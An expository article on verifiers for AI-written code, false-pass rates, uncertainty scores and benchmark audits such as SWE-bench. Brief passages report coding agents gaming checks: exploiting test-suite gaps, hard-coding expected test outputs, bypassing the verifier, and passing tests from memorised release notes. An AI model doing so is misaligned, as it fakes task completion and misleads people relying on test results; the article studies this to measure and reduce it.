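# Uncertainty scores for AI-generated code that has already passed a verifier

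## What a verifier checks and what its pass means

Large language models can write a program from a description in ordinary English. Some of these programs are wrong, so developers check them with a verifier before running them. A verifier is any automatic check that takes a program and returns accept or reject. Acceptance covers only what the verifier examines, so a verifier can accept a wrong program. Such a program is called a false pass, and it gets the same verdict as a correct one.

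An uncertainty score is a number computed for a program that has already passed a verifier, and it is meant to be higher when the program is more likely to be wrong. Developers can use it to decide which programs to run and which to hold back. *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues, April 2026) proposed such a score for scripts that control OpenROAD, an open-source program for designing computer chips. The score is based on the text of the final script, its repair history, and the share of the script that the verifier was able to examine. How much a score like this can add depends on what a pass means, which varies a great deal from one verifier to another.

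### From request to passed program

Much AI-written code now comes from coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" in pursuit of a goal. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a minimal agent called Ark to show the parts, and its central loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each turn, the loop sends the model the task and a record of everything done so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. The model returns one action: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. Ark carries out the action and adds the output to the record. The loop repeats until the model submits its finished patch or the number of turns reaches a fixed limit.

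*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) summarizes program repair in four steps: inspect the code, propose a patch, run the tests, and revise. The verifier is used in the third step. When a test fails, the error message goes into the model's next prompt and the model tries again. A program that finally passes may be the first attempt or the sixth, and the final verdict is the same either way. The sequence of attempts and verdicts leading to that pass is the repair history.

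In this loop, the verifier's verdict also affects how the program is written, because the model keeps rewriting it until it passes. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when an agent exploits gaps in a test suite to produce code that passes the given tests without solving the general problem.

### Four kinds of verifier

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) borrows two terms from logic, soundness and completeness, to describe what one would like from a code verifier. Let *Y* be the set of acceptable programs for some problem and *Z* the set that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (*Z* ⊆ *Y*) and complete if it accepts every acceptable program (*Y* ⊆ *Z*). A false pass is a program in *Z* but outside *Y*, so a sound verifier has none. Verifiers in everyday use are seldom sound with respect to what the user wanted, though they fall short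 in different ways.

A **structural verifier** inspects code without running it. The simplest is a parser, which rejects text that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker also rejects type errors, such as calling a number as if it were a function. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) had six open-weight models write TypeScript for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Forcing the models to respect types as they wrote cut compiler errors by 74.8%, whereas removing every syntax error would have cut them by only 9.0%. The models are old now, but the gap suggests that most of the errors a compiler catches are not syntax errors. Even so, a structural pass establishes only that the program is well formed, and a function that sorts a list backwards can still pass.

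A **test-based verifier** runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A pass establishes only that the code behaves correctly on those inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a task to recognise prime numbers where the only test is the number 3, so the program `return n == 3` passes. More tests make such false passes less likely but can't rule them out. Tests can also fail correct code. While assembling a benchmark of hardware code for *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found six supposedly buggy modules that did the same thing as the reference design and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator.

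A **proof checker** needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what must be true of the program's output. It tries to prove that this statement holds for every permitted input. If the checker's own code is correct, the checker is sound, meaning that every program it passes meets the specification. It is also incomplete, because no general method can settle every question about what programs do, so it rejects some correct programs when it cannot find a proof.

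A program can pass a verifier and still be wrong if its specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes with a valid proof. The specification may even be missing. When Vempaty and colleagues used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system built on the proof language Dafny, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, the clause that states what the output must satisfy. Dafny had proved that these programs were well formed and would terminate, but little about whether they computed the right thing. Most of them did, judging by HumanEval's tests.

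The last kind of verifier is a **model acting as judge**, a language model that reads the request and the code and gives a verdict without running anything. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used a very simple version, which asked "Does the code meet the requirement?" and allowed only yes or no. A judge can work from a request in ordinary language, without tests or a formal specification. Its pass means that a model read the code and reported no fault, which doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

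The evidence so far suggests that judges lean towards rejection. Across 12 models and 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules, Mahmud counted 325 rejections of correct code and 59 acceptances of buggy code. A verdict can also contradict the reasoning that follows it. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic, and concluded the opposite. One declared a circuit correct, then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict fixed all 15. Jin and Chen had found that asking for explanations and corrections made judges worse, which is consistent with Mahmud's results because their prompts put the verdict before the explanation. In Mahmud's experiments, too, an instruction to reason didn't help once the model had given its verdict.

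### Three standards of success

A pass is false if the program is wrong by some standard. Researchers use at least three such standards, and they differ widely.

The lowest standard a verifier can check is that the code runs without error. A higher one is that it does what the user asked. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) measured both in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, using input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. They put each script through a parser, ran the simulation for ten steps to expose crashes, and then had an expert check the scripts that passed against a list of physical settings such as temperature, time step and crystal spacing. Newer models raised the share of scripts that parsed from 74% to 91% within a year, but on the hardest task, a projectile striking a niobium target, one script in 80 was fully correct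 as generated. A simulation at the wrong temperature still runs without error, and its results may look plausible.

The third standard is that the person responsible for a codebase would accept the change. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Some patches failed to fix the problem, others broke something else, and many were badly written by the project's own conventions. This standard is the closest to real use but also the noisiest, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they were shown, all of which the projects had merged. Acceptance also depends on more than the code itself. In the survey reported in *Who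 Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willingly they would accept a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher.

The same program can therefore be a sound pass by the first standard and a false pass by the other two, so a false-pass rate is close to meaningless unless the standard is stated.

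### Counting the errors

Once a standard is fixed, the counting is simple, though the names cause endless confusion. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, 140 of them correct, and the verifier sorts them like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 133 | 24 | 157 |
| Rejected | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, 133/157, or 84.7%. The false discovery rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, 24/157, or 15.3%. The false positive rate is the share of all wrong programs that the verifier accepts, 24/60, or 40%.

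The same 24 false passes give a false discovery rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 40%. Someone deciding whether to run a program that has passed needs the false discovery rate. The false positive rate measures how well the verifier stops wrong programs, regardless of the mix of correct and wrong programs it receives. A weaker model might produce only 60 correct programs in 200. If the verifier still accepts 95% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, it will pass 57 correct programs and 56 wrong ones. The false discovery rate then rises to about 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

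Published papers use these terms loosely, so the denominator is always worth checking. Jayasuriya and colleagues report a "verifier false positive rate" of 20.0% and a precision of 80.0%. The two add up to 100%, so the first is a false discovery rate. In an appendix, METR uses "false positive rate" for the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge, which is precision, or one minus the false discovery rate. Papers also differ on which result counts as positive. Mahmud uses "buggy" and Jin and Chen use "correct", so an accepted bug is a false negative in Mahmud's paper and a false positive in Jin and Chen's.

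### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good at ranking programs, at giving accurate probabilities, or at both.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong programs above correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a score applied after the verifier, AUROC should be computed only on programs that passed. A score that only detects broken syntax could have a high AUROC over everything a model writes, but it wouldn't help here because the verifier has already rejected those programs.

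*Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines calibration in terms of confidence, the opposite of uncertainty. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for every *p* between 0 and 1, a fraction *p* of the predictions made with confidence *p* are correct. Real data never include enough cases at each exact value of *p*, so researchers use summary measures. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, written as 0 or 1, and lower is better.

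In a hypothetical set of ten programs that passed a verifier, eight are correct and two are wrong, and each has a score meant as its probability of being wrong. The correct programs score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80, and the wrong ones score 0.78 and 0.90. The wrong program has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a wrong and a correct program, so AUROC is 0.94. But the average score is 0.71 when only 20% of the programs are wrong, and the Brier score is a poor 0.38. If every program scored 0.20 instead, calibration over the ten programs would be perfect and the Brier score would improve to 0.16, but AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the score would no longer help choose between two programs.

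Real scores show the same split between ranking and calibration. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested a score based on the similarity among several generated programs, and found that it ranked programs reasonably well but was poorly calibrated on SQL and Java. Such a ranking is enough to discard the worst tenth of a batch, but before promising that no more than 5% of the programs that are run will be wrong, someone has to measure how often programs with a given score are wrong.

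### The OpenROAD pipeline

OpenROAD turns a description of a digital circuit's logic into a layout ready for manufacture, and engineers can control it with Python or Tcl scripts. The scripts in the running example work on *OpenDB*, the OpenROAD database that holds the chip design. They are fragile because they have to obtain objects in a set order. In an example from the OpenROAD documentation, a script creates a `Tech` object, loads the manufacturing technology into it, and then creates a `Design` from it. If the lines are swapped, each is still valid Python, but the script fails.

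The usual remedy is to run the script, read the error, fix the script and run it again. To avoid these slow repeated runs, Jayasuriya and colleagues moved all the repair before the first run. A language model first reads the request and draws a graph of the objects the task requires and the route to each, for instance from the design to a block to a net (a wire connecting components). Software checks the graph against a list of the objects and relations that exist in OpenROAD, and sends it back for correction until everything in it is on the list. The model then looks up documentation for each link in the graph and writes the script.

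The graph now serves as the contract for the script, though an approximate one. Jayasuriya and colleagues compared their graphs with ones recovered from working scripts, and the links matched with an F1 score of 0.68, where F1 combines precision with the share of true links found and 1 is perfect. Against this contract the verifier checks the script in four layers, and numbers its verdict by the layer that failed:

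| Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax: the script is not valid Python |
| 2 | Order of acquisition: the script obtains objects in the wrong order, uses an attribute that an object lacks, or mishandles an empty result |
| 3 | Valid calls: the script calls a method that does not match the documentation, or calls it on the wrong kind of object |
| 4 | Meaning: a language model judges that the script does not carry out the task |
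| 0 | The script passed every layer |

The first three layers are a structural verifier, and the fourth is a model that judges only scripts that have passed the first three. A verdict of 0 is a full pass, 1 is the earliest failure, and 4 is a near miss, so the numbers are not in order from good to bad.

After a failure, a controller can have the model rewrite the script with hints about the fault, look up fresh documentation for one link in the graph, or rebuild the graph and start over. It can also accept the script when "minor issues remain" and the meaning seems right, so a script may go forward without a clean 0. OpenROAD runs once per task regardless of the number of repairs, compared with an average of 1.77 runs for the repair-by-running method.

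The script counts as a success if that single run finishes within 120 seconds without raising an exception or crashing the process. This is the least strict of the three standards. Jayasuriya and colleagues argue that a clean run is "a strong proxy for correctness" because misuse of OpenROAD's commands typically raises an exception. That is reasonable for invented methods and missing objects, but a script that uses a real method to resize the wrong cell raises no exception if that cell exists. The full verifier's precision of 0.849 on single-step tasks therefore means that about 15% of the scripts it passed failed when run. It is unknown how many of the rest did the wrong thing.

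## How often passed code turns out to be wrong

The 15% failure rate among accepted OpenROAD scripts counts only scripts that crashed or timed out. To find other false passes, researchers have rechecked accepted programs by stricter standards, using larger test suites, comparisons with a reference fix, and human reviewers. For code written by language models, they found that between about 4% and about half of accepted programs were wrong. Much of that variation comes from differences in the standards and programs used, so an average would mean little. Nearly all of the evidence concerns test-based verifiers, but verifiers that use proofs can also accept wrong code if the specification is incomplete.

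### Plausible and correct patches

The problem predates language models. Researchers in automated program repair, who build tools that fix buggy code, call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests and *correct* if the repaired program does what it should. In their terms, a false pass is a plausible but incorrect patch.

Early repair tools generated many variants of a program and kept one that passed the tests. In 2015, Qi and colleagues reran archived patches from such tools. Some patches passed the tests but broke other functions of the program (recounted in Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). Others had only appeared to pass, because the test scripts checked a weak proxy for the program's output. The PHP tests even used the patched interpreter to help check its own results.

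Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, used one set of tests to guide the repair of small programs and a separate, independently written set to judge the repaired programs. Patches built with stronger tests did better on the separate set. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted, meaning they passed the tests they were written against without solving the general problem.

When the tool that writes the patches is weak, false passes can greatly outnumber correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from PraPR, an older tool, of which 83 were labeled correct, a false discovery rate of 96%. Language models have a much lower rate, mainly because far more of the code they write is correct to begin with.

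### Running more tests

LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of programming-contest problems with its own private tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took language-model solutions that had passed those tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice website with separate tests. LeetCode's tests exposed errors in about 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Contest problems specify the required output, so these verdicts are less open to dispute than most others in this section.

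The obvious remedy is to add tests, but random tests soon stop helping. Suppose that a single random test exposes a particular wrong program with probability *p*. If *n* tests were independent, the chance that at least one exposes it would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. In practice the tests resemble one another, and a program that survives one will probably survive similar ones. Ma and colleagues account for this by replacing *n* with an effective number of tests:

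*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*ρ* is the average correlation between tests in whether they expose the error. As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/*ρ*, so the chance of exposing the error levels off at 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*). With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.05, 100 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones and expose the error 83% of the time. A thousand tests expose it 87% of the time, and adding more can't raise the chance above 88%. Ma and colleagues found the same levelling off in real wrong submissions to 1,840 contest problems.

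A verifier for bug fixes in large projects may skip existing tests that would be useful. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the other test files too. Of 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests, 7.8% failed this fuller check.

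Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that even the full set of tests missed. For each patch, a language model wrote tests designed to pass with the AI patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. A difference is not always an error, because the request may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, leaving 51 undecided. From this they estimated that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong, the same arithmetic would give about 31%, so the estimate depends heavily on what the vague requests meant.

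One of their examples shows how a wrong patch can pass the tests. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were integers. The AI patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

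### Tests aimed at likely mistakes

Tests that target particular mistakes catch more errors than random tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built such tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages, using GPT-5 for most of the writing.

The first stage looks for code that no test runs. The model writes new tests based on the bug report, the developers' fix and the existing tests. It then loosens any new tests that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, software computes a program slice, the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or are affected by them. A coverage tool reports which lines in the slice no test runs, and the model writes tests to run them.

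A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for faults that the first stage misses. The model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. A majority vote of three language-model judgements decides whether each mutant is relevant to the reported bug and whether it behaves differently from the developers' fix. If a mutant behaves differently but still passes, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant behaves the same but fails, the model loosens the test that was too strict.

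Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 of these patches. The initial set of varied tests rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The coverage step raised that to 198, and the mutant step raised it to 251.

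Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed an edge case. Only 14 were type mismatches, boundary violations or off-by-one errors.

The 19.8% is an imperfect measure of the false discovery rate because it counts every rejection as an error in the patch. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks in which their new tests required details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests by hand. Excluding these tasks lowers the count to 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total. Their leading example is also debatable. It concerns a request for Django to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable. The developers' fix first converts the password to text, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. That could be a real bug, but the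 request as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, required stronger evidence before calling a patch wrong. They examined 1,854 distinct passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection built like SWE-bench. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models labeled it wrong and a script produced the same output on the original code and the developers' fix but a different output on the AI patch, proving that the patch broke something. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and a further 37.3% remained undetermined. The rule misses incomplete fixes, which leave a fault in place without breaking anything new.

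However, two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong without seeing the verdicts, and one agreed with the verdict on only 10 of them, the other on 12. The true share could therefore be somewhat below 26% or well above it. The 26% figure also comes from a small model, whose patches are probably worse than those of the best agents. False passes were not confined to difficult tasks. When tasks were grouped by how many of eight attempts passed, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches in each group were wrong.

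### Tests written by agents

Both methods need the developers' fix as a reference. A new problem has no such fix, so an agent working on one often writes its own tests, which may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the bug. In a controlled study that Wu and colleagues describe, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) then failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. Both shares rose when the models revised their patches against the generated tests.

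Newer agents still struggle to write tests that separate good patches from bad ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had 12 agent configurations write tests for 619 programming tasks. They then ran each set of tests on a fixed pool of patches that other agents had written, 27,749 of them correct and 54,830 incorrect according to the benchmarks' official tests. Four of the configurations did as follows:

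| Model writing the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

A task counts in the last column only if the tests failed on the original bug, passed with the developers' fix, rejected every incorrect patch and accepted every correct one. Each task had around 130 patches and a single mistake was enough to fail, so the low numbers partly reflect how many patches there were. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks on which most agents could easily reproduce the bug.

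The trade-off in the middle columns matters more in practice. Of the 200 programs in the earlier example, 140 are correct and 60 are wrong. Tests that perform like GPT-5.6 Sol's would accept about 70 correct programs and 7 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 9%, but would reject half of the correct programs. Tests that perform like Claude Opus 4.8's would accept about 107 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, a rate of 13%. The stricter tests look safer if only false passes count, but they are much worse for someone who needs the programs they reject.

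The official tests that supply the labels also have gaps. In a task for Caddy, a web server, the official tests check the order of network addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. The bug report mentions neither requirement. Some of the disagreements that Lu and colleagues count as mistakes are therefore different interpretations of an unclear request.

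### Review by maintainers

Running more tests cannot show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. The most direct evidence on this is METR's study, introduced above, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

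Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge in 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones after this adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 35 points below without it. Both gaps are differences between shares of all tasks, so neither is the share of passing patches that were wrong.

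Only some rejections point to a false pass. For anyone who wants to run the program, a patch is a false pass if it has a core failure, meaning that it leaves the reported problem unfixed or contains bugs, or if it breaks other code. A patch with poor style may still work, though it will make the project harder to maintain.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core failures. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and maintainers objected only to their quality. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches therefore overstates how much of the code would misbehave.

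METR warns against reading the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch in response to review comments. The maintainers worked on old issues without their normal automated checks, and they may have recognised some human patches that their projects had already merged. METR also found the gap widening by about 10 points a year, but that trend was statistically weak, and weaker still when METR included only the best model at each date.

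This kind of noise is normal in code review. In an earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from automated repair tools, and five developers judged each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%).

Another way to count errors is to track which accepted changes later need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* did this for pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge. In the same projects over the same period, 74 of 2,012 merged changes by AI agents (3.7%) later needed a confirmed fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 by humans (2.3%). These rates are far lower than the others because they cover only code that a maintainer had chosen to merge, and only faults that someone noticed and repaired.

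### Correct code that fails

Tests also reject correct code, which makes every figure that uses them as the standard harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked functions that the task description never mentioned. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

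OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 broken tasks. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same set and found 249 broken tasks. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

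Those percentages look low beside the results of Yu and colleagues, whose stronger tests cut agents' scores by an average of 16 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. But OpenAI counted tasks rather than patches, and only tasks in which weak tests were the main problem. Reviewers also never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. It is much harder for a test suite to stop every wrong patch than to look adequate to a reviewer.

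Tests that are too strict seem to be at least as common as tests that are too weak. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that would reject a reasonable fix. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks where the answer was already known, they caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the acceptable ones. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, 61% passed.

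That 61% is an upper bound, because loosened tests also let more wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests now passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. METR's smaller check is another reason for caution, since its maintainers would have merged a patch that had failed the tests for only one of 27 issues.

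If all the patches that passed the loosened tests were correct, a typical top-30 agent would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9 points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. The two corrections partly cancel in a benchmark score, but they apply to different patches, and an uncertainty score has to be judged patch by patch. If the labels come from overly strict tests, an uncertainty score will be penalized for correctly rating a patch as safe.

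Sometimes a verdict is wrong because of a fault in the software that reads the test logs, not in the code or the test. According to Wu and colleagues, UTBoost changed 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified by repairing that software alone.

### Code fitted to the check

Most of the false passes described so far look like ordinary mistakes that the tests didn't cover. Others come from code fitted to the check, which in the simplest case returns the expected answer without computing it. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) covers repairs to programs after a change in a library they depend on, and reports two repairs by Qwen3.6 that hard-coded the output of a typical test.

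An agent with access to its working environment may also bypass the verifier. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a bypass rate of 10.2% on SWE-Marathon, another coding benchmark. That rate is a share of all runs, so it can't be compared directly with shares of passing programs. More attempts against the same tests also increase the chance of producing code fitted to them.

A model can also pass a test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of the version that introduced it. The resulting code may well be correct, but passing is weak evidence of how often the model will be right on problems it hasn't seen.

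### Newer models

Most of these rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models write correct programs more often, which by itself should lower the false discovery rate of any given verifier. That doesn't mean the verifier catches a larger share of the wrong ones.

A security patch can pass a narrow check without doing the whole job. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 112 vulnerabilities. The narrow check tested whether an attack on the vulnerability still worked after the patch. The pass rate on this check rose steadily towards 100% from one model to the next. The pass rate on the developers' own tests also rose but stayed well below it, and roughly one in three patches that stopped the attack would still fail those tests.

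The most recent figures on how well AI-generated code meets maintainers' standards come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Its FrontierCode benchmark grades patches against criteria written by experienced maintainers. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in review, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and the others earn a weighted score for quality and correctness. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the October 2026 version. Scores weighted this way can't be converted into a false-pass rate, and Cognition chose the tasks to be difficult, but the results suggest that maintainers would still object to much in the best models' work. Cognition also reports that its grading has an 81% lower false positive rate than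 SWE-bench Pro's, but each task took about 40 hours to prepare, which few people could spend on a program they want to run once.

When a model writes fewer wrong programs, those that remain may be harder to detect. In *Accepted but Wrong*, a typical test accepted 52% of the wrong repairs by gpt-oss-20b, an older open-weight model. Adding one edge case cut that to 11%. GPT-5.6 Luna produced fewer wrong repairs, but the typical test accepted 71% of them, and 48% still passed with the edge case added. The false positive rates for GPT-5.6 Luna come from only 23 wrong programs in nine groups of related tasks, so they could easily change with more data.

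## The argument for grading a pass, and the objections

False passes are a reason to distrust a bare verdict. They are not yet a reason to attach a number to it, because the number might be uninformative, or might change nothing that anyone does. The case for an uncertainty score needs four premises:

1. Verifiers accept some wrong programs.
2. The programs that pass differ in their chance of being wrong.
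3. Part of that difference is visible before anyone runs the program in earnest.
4. The right thing to do with a passed program depends on how large that chance is.

If all four premises hold, a score can improve on the verdict alone. Whether a particular score does so has to be measured, and a serious objection to each premise has to be answered first.

### When the verifier is a proof checker

The first premise clearly holds for tests, structural checks and model judges. A machine-checked proof looks like an exception, because a sound checker accepts only programs that meet their specification, which seems to leave nothing to grade.

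That is right whenever the specification is beyond doubt. Few people would dispute a requirement that a program never read past the end of an array. A specification is open to doubt when it has to capture what somebody wanted, and language models now write many of these specifications too.

Vempaty and colleagues built a system called VCG, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny specification, a program and a proof, and software then translates the verified program into Rust. Every finished program had passed Dafny, had at least one postcondition tied to the specification, and had passed the examples in the problem description. Even so, 11.5% of the finished programs for a set of short exercises failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of those for a set of LeetCode problems. Faulty tests or translation errors may explain some of these failures, but a specification that misses part of the request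 would produce the same result.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an error of this kind in AI-written code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. One routine packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed the prover's checks and the tests for the smallest version. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

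Requiring a proof exposes some bad specifications, because no program can meet an impossible one. It is much worse at exposing specifications that are too weak. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a benchmark for the proof language Lean and found 81 reference specifications that misstated their task. Of these, 17 were weaker than they should have been, for instance because they left out a condition. Claude proved programs correct against 13 of those 17 and against 21 of the other 64.

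So after a proof, the uncertainty is about the specification rather than the program. *SWE-Proof* uses a panel of language models to audit its specifications and calls their verdicts "evidence rather than proof". That evidence can be stronger or weaker, so a pass can still be graded.

### The probability of perfection

Safety engineers were attaching probabilities to proofs long before language models wrote code. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits the idea to Bev Littlewood, who proposed it nearly a decade earlier. The probability is that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail, however long it runs. Perfection differs from correctness because correctness is relative to stated requirements, which may be wrong.

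The idea solved a mismatch in certification. Regulators set limits on how often a system may fail, such as once in a billion flight hours, while proofs and reviews look for faults and have nothing to do with rates. Since perfect software never fails, the two are related by

P(failure on one use) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on one use | imperfect)

and the chance of failure can't exceed the chance of imperfection. Over a long life the gain is larger. If *p* is the probability that the software has no faults, and *q* is its chance of failing on each use if it does have one, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance of surviving *n* independent uses as

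*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 uses is still just over 99%. If the software were certain to contain such a fault, the chance would be less than one in 20,000.

Rushby defines a program's probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable engineers, working in a comparable way, might have written for the same problem. This answers the objection that a finished program is simply right or wrong, so it makes no sense to talk about its "chance" of being wrong. The probability will usually be lower for harder problems. The collection of programs is imaginary for a nuclear reactor but almost real for a language model, because anyone can ask the model for several hundred programs and count the perfect ones.

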